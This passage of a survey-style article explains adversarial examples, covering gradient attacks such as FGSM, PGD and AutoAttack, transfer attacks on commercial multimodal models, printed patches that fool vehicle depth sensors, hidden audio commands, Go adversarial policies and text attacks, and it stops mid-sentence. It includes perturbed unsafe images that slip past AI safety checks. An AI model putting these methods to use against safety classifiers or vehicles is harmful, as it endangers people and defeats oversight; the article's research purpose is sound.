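# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and text models: why they exist at every scale and what defeating them would require

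## What an adversarial example is and how one is found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would not. In the textbook case, an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a pattern too faint for people to see, and the classifier mislabels the photograph with high confidence. Researchers first described such inputs for deep neural networks in 2013 and have since produced them for models that handle text, speech, video and computer files. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still describes protection against them as a well-known challenge that needs more research.

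Adversarial examples are of practical interest because people who write viruses want to get them past malware filters. They are also of scientific interest because a network may label 95% of ordinary pictures correctly and then fail on nearly all of them after a change that nobody can see. This means the network has not learned quite what its test score suggests.

### Scores, loss and gradient

An image classifier is a function from numbers to numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input numbers, which programmers usually rescale from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. The classifier outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. It computes these scores from the input using its weights, often many millions of numbers, which training adjusts.

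Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is calculated by converting the model's scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and taking minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gives it 1%.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number that might change grows. In training, an algorithm computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the 3,072 input numbers, and adjusts the input to raise the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents the attack this way and adds that its success should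 not really be surprising, because ordinary training minimises the average loss on typical inputs and its objective does not account for an attacker.

### The definition and the budget

Write f(x) for the list of scores on input x, y for the correct class and δ (delta) for the change that the attacker adds. Then δ is a successful attack if

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score, ‖δ‖ is a norm, meaning a measure of the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. The altered picture must also remain a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1.

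Human judgment enters this formula only through the choice of ε, which has to be small enough that the true label stays the same everywhere within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses limits that earlier researchers had chosen with this in mind.

Most papers measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For small colour images such as those in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. This lets all 3,072 values in an image change at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of its range. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which allows an attacker to shift one value by half its range or every value by a little over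 2 steps. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an L2 size of about 1.74, so the two budgets permit quite different changes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, *RobustBench* sets the L-infinity budget at 4/255.

Neither norm matches human perception well. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left can produce a large L2 change that no viewer would notice. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to changes that are small under these norms as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

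### One step and many steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack that works, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. Every input number moves by the full budget, up if increasing it raises the loss and down if increasing it lowers the loss. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made one of the tested neural networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is large, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

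For a purely linear model this single step is the best possible attack within the L-infinity budget. For a network with curved responses it may not be, because the slopes at the starting point can mislead a few steps away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the slopes afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the allowed region if the step moved it outside. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each number to within ε of its original value.

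Two steps on a two-number input show the difference. Take x = (0.5, 0.5), a budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.06 and an invented classifier with two classes. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the two numbers, and suppose the right class leads the wrong one by

lead = 0.25 − 3d₁ + d₂ − 20d₁d₂.

The loss rises as the lead falls, and a negative lead means a wrong answer. At the start, the slopes of the lead are −3 and +1, so the attacker raises the first number and lowers the second. This gives (0.56, 0.44) and shrinks the lead to 0.082. The slopes there are −1.8 and −0.2. Because the second slope is now negative too, the attacker raises both numbers, to (0.62, 0.50). The first number is over its limit of 0.60, so projection brings it back to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.50) the lead is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong. The one-step attack with the same budget would have gone directly to (0.60, 0.40), where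 the lead is +0.05 and the classifier is still right.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They had worried that it would get stuck, since a deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high, which suggested that an attacker who relies on gradients gains little by searching further, though isolated, much higher peaks could still exist. Durgule (2026) used typical current settings in a small study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, running PGD from a random point for 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each and keeping the worst result from three restarts.

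### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the targeted form, looking for the smallest change to an image, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen label. They made AlexNet, the leading image network of the time, label many unrelated pictures "ostrich". A single targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, but trying several wrong classes in turn often finds errors that an untargeted attack misses.

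Computing a gradient requires the weights. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers, and grey-box when it falls in between. A black-box attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, search at random, or build the example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. White-box attacks matter even where no real attacker would have the weights, because they test the worst case.

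### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This count can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it, because a successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, while a weak attack may fail even on a vulnerable input.

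Mądry and colleagues published figures that make this concrete. They tested one CIFAR-10 network, which had already met adversarial examples during its training, at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| Gradient sign, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Only the estimate of its robustness falls.

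Worse, an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a thousand doesn't change its answers, but the probability of the predicted class then rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found something close to this in a published model, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work again. Another published model had 89.48% accuracy under their version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0% when they changed the loss.

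Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks:

- PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The settings are the same for every model, so a researcher cannot weaken the attack by tuning it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original publication reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

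*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind *RobustBench*. Standard attacks are unreliable on models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run their own optimisation on each input, so *RobustBench* excludes these models. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which an evaluator should add adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. Methods that prove robustness instead give a lower bound on accuracy under attack, often far below the accuracy measured by running attacks.

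### How text differs

Words cannot change by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. All further computation uses those numbers. A text classifier outputs one score per class, while a language model that writes text outputs one score for each token that might come next.

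Text models therefore have a loss and a gradient too, at the level of embeddings. But a small step away from one token's embedding usually leads to a point that belongs to no token, so nobody can type it. To get round this for inputs made of discrete units, Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggested choosing, among the permitted neighbours of the current input, the one whose change best matches the direction of the gradient (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first presented in 2013). Their budget for a spam email would be the number of words the spammer may alter without losing the message. Since a reader can see every changed word, the test for text is whether the meaning is preserved.

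### The discovery in 2013

By 2004, spammers knew how to get past simple linear filters by adding "good" words to their messages. Biggio and colleagues added a general method, gradient descent with projection, that worked on any classifier with a usable gradient. They tried it on malware detectors that counted keywords in the structure of PDF files. Deleting content could break a file, so the attack only added keywords. Five to ten additions got past a linear detector almost every time, and an attacker who had only a substitute detector, trained on 100 files, did nearly as well. Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant because their response had flat regions where the gradient was close to zero. The attack did far better once the researchers also steered it towards files that resembled legitimate ones.

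Szegedy and colleagues reached the same idea independently through work on image recognition, and theirs was the result that surprised people. They found an adversarial example close to every image they tried, although it had seemed that networks that generalised well to new pictures should be at least as reliable on slightly altered copies of pictures they already classified correctly. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Many of the adversarial images also fooled networks with other designs or other training data.

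"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) tentatively suggests that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Szegedy and his colleagues said they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

### Evidence about the cause

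Later studies vary in how much they reveal about the cause of adversarial examples. Demonstrations on new models and new kinds of input show how widespread the weakness is but don't explain it. Comparisons across model sizes and amounts of data can show whether ordinary progress reduces it, provided the training method stays the same. Mathematical proofs can show that every classifier of a certain kind must have adversarial examples, or that learning to resist them takes more data, but their relevance depends on whether real images and networks meet the assumptions.

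The best evidence about what causes adversarial examples comes from experiments in which researchers alter the training data, retrain the network and check whether its vulnerability changes as predicted. Measurements inside a network can trace how a tiny change to the input grows into a wrong answer, but a pattern that accompanies the error may not cause it. Comparisons with human and animal vision, which evolved, provide evidence on whether any good recogniser would have this weakness or only the present kind. Defences also test the explanations, because a defence that addresses the true cause should withstand attackers who know about it. A defence that comes with a proof withstands every attack that stays within a certified radius around each input.

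## Where adversarial examples have been observed

Researchers have produced adversarial examples for systems that process images and text, estimate distances, transcribe speech, scan files and play board games. The permitted change depends on the input. For a photograph, it is usually a shift of a few brightness levels per pixel; for a recording, it is faint noise; for a file, it is added content that doesn't stop the file from working; and for a game, it is any legal move.

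### Photographs shown to commercial models

Researchers first found adversarial examples in networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude describe images in free text, and their weights are secret, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient through them. Attackers therefore work on public substitutes, mostly versions of CLIP, an image encoder trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Each of these embeddings represents a whole picture or caption rather than a single token.

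The attacker picks a source picture, say of a dog, and a target picture, say of a street market, and solves

maximise cos(g(x + δ), g(x_target)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where g is the public encoder and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After a few hundred steps in the style of PGD, the dog picture has an embedding close to the market's. The attacker then sends it to the commercial model and asks for a description.

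Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested an attack of this kind, M-Attack-V2, on 100 pairs of pictures. They counted a success when a language model scored the answer's similarity to the target at 0.3 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives a repeat with 1,000 pairs:

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
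|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |

The rate at 16/255 was 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Small differences between these figures mean little, since the rate on GPT-6 Luna at 16/255 rose from 58% to 76% in another test of 100 pairs.

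The largest budget, 16/255, is four times the usual limit for ImageNet photographs, and people can sometimes see the change. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to pick out the altered pictures, the participants flagged 42% of them at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, compared with 2% and 7% of the unaltered ones. The results at 8/255 are therefore better evidence of errors that a person would not make. At that budget, the attack still succeeded about half the time on the GPT-6 models.

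Two other groups got similar results with a stricter threshold of 0.5. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three CLIP encoders to attack 24 models. At 16/255, the average success rate was 77% against ten leading commercial models and 82% against fourteen other widely used ones. The lowest rate was 49%, on Seed 2.0. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested its own attack on five newer models with 1,000 pairs each. Success ranged from 56% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81% on Gemini-3.7-Flash, with Claude-Opus-5 at 76%.

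Adversarial examples also cause errors in tasks other than captioning. When Nie and colleagues altered pictures that came with questions, the average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 61% to 16%. They also altered pictures with violent, sexual, shocking and illegal content and asked two models whether each picture was unsafe. GPT-5.5 detected 76% of the original pictures and 9% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 66% and 1%.

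Simple methods of cleaning the input help only partly. Jia and colleagues applied six methods, including JPEG compression and a learned filter, and the average attack success rate on six commercial models fell from 86% to 69%. Zhao and colleagues reduced the rate to between 6% and 8% on three older models by adding noise and regenerating the image with a diffusion model, but at that strength the method comes close to generating a new image.

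### Printed and physical objects

An attacker in the physical world cannot set pixel values directly, so the change has to remain effective across different distances, angles and lighting, and after a camera captures it. The pattern is usually confined to an area, such as a patch or the back of a car, but can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes within it. Much recent work attacks depth estimation, in which a vehicle or robot estimates how far away things are.

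Some depth estimation systems use a single camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which studies scratches on the lens, cites printed patches by Cheng and colleagues that caused mean depth errors above 6 metres in real driving video. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected patterns of light onto an object. They measured the effect of each pattern in the real scene and generated new patterns from the best ones, which accounted for the projector and the room without modelling either. Parts of the object disappeared from the estimated scene.

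Other systems use two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures, measures how far it has shifted, and computes

depth = focal length × distance between cameras ÷ shift.

Stripes make the shift ambiguous. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.12 metres apart and the true shift is 12 pixels, so the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match just as well and give distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

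*DepthVanish* (2025) describes striped patches that misled two leading neural networks for estimating depth from stereo images, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, as well as commercial Intel RealSense cameras. Plain repeating textures had worked on digital images but did poorly once printed, and adding regular gaps between the repeats made the printed patches effective. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole vehicle. In tests with Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform, an automated car behind the covered vehicle kept its speed and lane and ran into it.

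In September 2026 a team led by Sara Rampazzi reported that projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car made a system judge part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). The university gave no success rates. The same weakness appeared in both conventional algorithms and AI models, and a striped fence can trigger it with no attacker present. At least part of the fault therefore lies in the matching of repeated patterns, which would mislead even a method that had learned nothing from data.

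### Speech and files

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that turns sound samples into text. It splits a recording into 50 frames per second and outputs a probability for every letter and for a blank in each frame. Merging repeats and dropping blanks gives the text, so many different sequences of letters and blanks can produce the same phrase. The loss for a phrase is minus the logarithm of the total probability of these sequences, which a standard algorithm computes quickly.

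Carlini and Wagner used full access to a speech recogniser's weights to find noise that would make it transcribe a recording as a phrase they chose. They minimised the size of the noise plus a multiple of the model's loss on that phrase, and lowered the permitted peak of the noise after each success until they could find no solution. They tried ten randomly chosen wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings, and every attempt produced the exact phrase. On average, the noise peaked 31 decibels below the recording, at about 3% of its loudest sample. The method also hid speech by making the output blank. With somewhat louder noise, 20 decibels below the original, it made the model transcribe classical music as sentences.

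These examples went straight into the program as files, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid the noise beneath louder sounds that mask it for the human ear. The noise was effectively inaudible in a listening study, and the attack still succeeded on every targeted sentence. The team also made perturbations that survive simulated room distortions, but did not achieve a reliable attack through the air. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, got a speech classifier to give the label they wanted in 87% of attempts without knowing its design or parameters.

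Some audio attacks also affect human listeners, though less than they affect machines. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), which shares its main title with Carlini and Wagner's earlier paper, overlaid a vocal mask on recordings. Five speech recognisers then had an average word error rate of 64%, compared with 28% for human listeners.

An attacker trying to evade a malware detector can change a file in any way that keeps it working, because nobody looks at the input. The PDF attacks of 2013 kept the files working by only adding keywords, so the weakness is not specific to images or audio.

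### The game of Go

Go programs are a hard test because they play far better than any human and learn by playing against themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available program. Their attacker could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. They trained it against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

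The resulting program loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo in 97% of 1,000 games. KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move in those games, which makes it stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

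In Go, as in the other cases, an opponent steers the program into an error that a person would avoid. However, no single Go input is close to a normal one in the way that an altered photograph is.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version beat the old attacker, but a retrained one won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
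- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which scans the board with small filters, with a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the board to one another. The ring attack worked on that too.

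The third result rules out the convolutional design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

### Transfer between models

Researchers measure transfer by making adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and submitting them unchanged to another. They count the second model's errors, excluding inputs it got wrong before they were altered. Targeted transfer is rarer and more informative because the second model must give the specific wrong answer the attacker chose.

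An attack's success rate varies widely with both the models used to build it and the model it targets. Zhao and colleagues ran one attack with two different pairs of CLIP encoders, which cut a picture into square patches before processing it. The pair with patches 32 pixels wide succeeded on 70% of pictures against Claude 3.7 and 79% against GPT-4o, while the pair with patches 14 pixels wide succeeded on 6% and 94%. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that altered both pictures and their captions succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano but 33% on GPT-5 Nano. In Go, Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although their human expert beat Leela Zero with the same idea. The attacker's exact moves were suited to KataGo, but several programs shared the underlying weakness.

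High rates usually take deliberate effort. AttackVLM, an older method that uses one encoder at a time, succeeded on at most 5% of pictures across the six commercial models that Zhao and colleagues attacked. Their own method uses several encoders and averages the gradient over ten random crops of the picture. Write the gradient from one crop as μ + ξ, where μ is the part common to all crops and ξ is specific to that crop, with variance σ². Averaging K crops leaves μ unchanged and reduces the variance of the rest to at most

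σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²,

where ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. If they are uncorrelated, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth. Several encoders serve the same end, because a direction that works on all of them is less likely to depend on any one.

Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, they can't be explained by accidents of a single network, such as its random starting weights. If they came from such accidents, a perturbation made for one network would be an arbitrary direction for any other. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. The second network should then respond as it does to random noise, which hardly affects it at such small sizes. Instead it often makes an error, and in a targeted attack it describes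 the scene the attacker chose, out of countless possible ones, so the two networks must have something in common.

It is less clear what these models have in common. It could be their training data, their design, the features they learned or an actual component, since many image-reading models, as Jia and colleagues note, are built on ready-made encoders such as CLIP. But a shared component cannot explain every case. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that perturbations made on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier with no language part, misled multimodal models including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o on 66% of pictures with yes-or-no questions and 75% with open ones. Nie and colleagues also amplified their perturbations to make them visible and found outlines of the target scene, which suggests that the attack adds features that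 many networks use. Experiments that alter the training data test this idea directly, and a rival explanation attributes transfer to similar overlaps between features stored inside different networks.

### One pattern for many inputs

An ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern v, no larger than the budget, for which

argmax f(x + v) ≠ argmax f(x)

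on most pictures x. An attacker can find one by running PGD on the total loss over many pictures while allowing only one shared change, and must then test it on pictures that played no part in the search. Researchers described such patterns for image classifiers in 2017, and *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) took the idea to sound.

In a linear classifier, a single pattern can change the class of many pictures. If the right class leads by w·x + b, adding the pattern −ε · sign(w) reduces the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whatever the picture. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the lead falls by about 0.96, so every picture whose lead was smaller changes class. In a deep network, the gradient of the lead differs from picture to picture. A pattern that works on most pictures must therefore follow a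 direction that many of those gradients have in common, which means the network's weak points around different pictures are related.

Patches can also be universal, although they are bold and cover only part of the view. The patches in *DepthVanish* work in any scene. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a search over simple patterns. The resulting patches worked on street scenes left out of the search, in a driving simulator and on a real ground vehicle. The search produced much the same structure for different networks.

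### From demonstrations to real attacks

One successful attack proves that a system has adversarial examples. Cases range from PDF files to the game of Go, so no single sense, task or network design is responsible. The cause may still differ between cases. Stripes defeat depth algorithms that involve no training, while the pixel patterns used against commercial models come from the gradients of trained encoders. Success rates alone are not enough to tell whether the causes differ.

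Success rates also don't measure how often attacks happen, because they count only attempted attacks. Little is publicly known about how common attacks are. Spammers were evading real filters by 2004, and Go players have used the ring attack to beat several leading programs. The driving results, by contrast, come from simulators, recorded video and controlled tests, and researchers submitted the pictures that fooled the commercial models. Few reports of harm would be weak evidence of safety, because when an altered picture gets past a moderation system, the system records it as harmless and the operator may never find out.

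## Searching for adversarial text

A failed search for adversarial text may mean that the model has no adversarial examples of the kind sought, or that the search missed them. This ambiguity hardly matters for an ordinary image classifier, because PGD usually finds an error if there is one within the perturbation budget.

### Why text is harder

The number of possible inputs is not the main obstacle to finding adversarial text, because image attacks succeed with far more. Twenty free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 10⁹⁴ strings, far too many to try. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. PGD still often needs only 20 steps to find one that the classifier misclassifies. PGD succeeds because neighbouring images have nearly the same loss, so the gradient remains a fair guide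 for changes anywhere within the budget.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's pixels can. An attacker either replaces a token or leaves it alone, and the new token's embedding may be far from the old one's. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) points out that inserting the word "not" can negate a whole sentence.

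Researchers set two kinds of task. In the first, which matches the usual definition of an adversarial example, the attacker alters an existing text so that a classifier mislabels it while readers still understand it as before. In the second, the attacker may choose any tokens, often gibberish, and tries to make a language model continue them with a particular word or phrase. The attacker has to preserve meaning only in the first task, but the search problem is much the same in both.

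### Keeping the meaning

Many attacks on text classifiers swap words for synonyms and use automatic filters to reject swaps that change the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested two of the best-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the paper proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. The swaps also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. In one film review, they turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, but many readers would also judge the altered review negative.

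Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until they matched human judgment, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the remaining examples are convincing. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT, a widely used language network, label the sentence positive.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also reports that a large share of the substitutes chosen by four common methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning, and that the usual filters miss many of them. Many of these errors involve words with several senses. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the example of "claim responsibility" becoming "petition responsibility". In that study, people still classified the altered texts about as well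 as the originals, and at least 20% of the altered texts were of very high quality.

The choice of search method makes little difference under strict limits on changes in meaning. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) tested many methods against BERT classifiers. The established search methods succeeded on nearly all texts without the limits, but on only roughly 17% to 22% with them. Trying permitted words at random until something worked did almost as well in both settings. The strict limits left an average of 0.72 permitted substitutes per word, so a search could try nearly every permitted text. The low success rate therefore probably reflects a shortage of permitted texts.

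Misspellings give an attacker more options than whole-word changes, because readers correct them without effort. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The attack succeeded on 98% of stories. When crowd workers sorted the stories, their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on altered ones that had all fooled the classifier. When the same method replaced whole words, under strict limits on changes in meaning, it produced adversarial versions of only 2% of the sentences that a sentiment classifier had got right.

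Adversarial text in the strict sense is plentiful for character-level models, but scarcer when every altered word must be replaced with a true synonym.

### Hard in the worst case

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best set of word replacements is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers. Convex functions are shaped like a bowl and are among the easiest to minimise when the inputs can vary smoothly.

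Their proof uses a very simple model. Each word has a number, and the attacker can keep the word or swap it for one whose number is zero. The model adds up the numbers, and the attacker wants the total to be as close as possible to a target. If the numbers are 14, 23, 31 and 47 and the target is 61, the attacker keeps the words with 14 and 47. If the numbers could vary freely, gradient descent would easily find the minimum. Because each word is either kept or swapped, the attacker has to solve the subset-sum problem, and no known method does that quickly in every case. With 100 words, there are about 10³⁰ subsets.

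An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case. Computing an image classifier's exact robust accuracy is also NP-hard, but PGD works well on most images. The theorem implies that probably no fast search is guaranteed to work on every text classifier, but it doesn't show how hard the typical case is.

Lei and colleagues also found a condition under which a simple search does come with a guarantee. Let f(S) be the best score that an attacker can reach by changing only the words in the set S. The function is submodular if extra words bring diminishing returns:

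f(S ∪ {w}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {w}) − f(T) whenever T contains S.

A greedy search, which always makes the single most useful change next, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if earlier changes never make a later one more useful. This condition has been proved for two simplified networks, one of which had a single number as its memory. Large language models are unlikely to meet it, because the effect of one word depends on the others. For example, adding both "not" and "bad" to a review can have an effect that can't be predicted from either word alone.

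### Estimating the effect of a swap

The simplest search treats a swap as if it were a small step. If e_a is the current token's embedding, e_b the replacement's, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, then

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L.

HotFlip scores every swap with this first-order estimate, which applies Biggio and colleagues' idea of matching permitted changes to the gradient. With 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, there are a million possible single swaps. Testing each one would take a million runs of the model, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all of them.

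The trouble is that the estimate assumes a constant slope. Take an invented model in which each embedding is a single number e and the loss is 2e − e². The current token is at 0, where the slope is 2, and the attacker wants to raise the loss. Two replacements are available:

| Replacement at | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.19 |
| 3 | +6 | −3 |

The attacker would choose the second token and make the attack worse. The error grows with the square of the distance, so the second jump, which is 30 times as long as the first, has an error 900 times as large. Lei and colleagues give this as a reason gradient-based attacks do poorly on text, since even synonyms may have embeddings that are far apart.

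### Mixtures of tokens

A second approach makes the problem continuous, solves it with gradients and converts the answer back into text. GBDA, the method of Guo and colleagues, assigns every position i a set of probabilities πᵢⱼ, one for each token j in the vocabulary, and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings:

eᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ eⱼ.

The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. After the descent, the attacker draws tokens from the probabilities and checks whether the text fools the model.

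The weakness is that an average of tokens is usually not a token. Suppose that two tokens lie at −1 and +1 and that the loss is 1 − e². An equal mixture lies at 0, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1, but at both real tokens the loss is 0. The optimiser would report a perfect attack that nobody can type. GBDA reduces this risk by adding random noise gᵢⱼ to the underlying scores θᵢⱼ and dividing by a temperature T:

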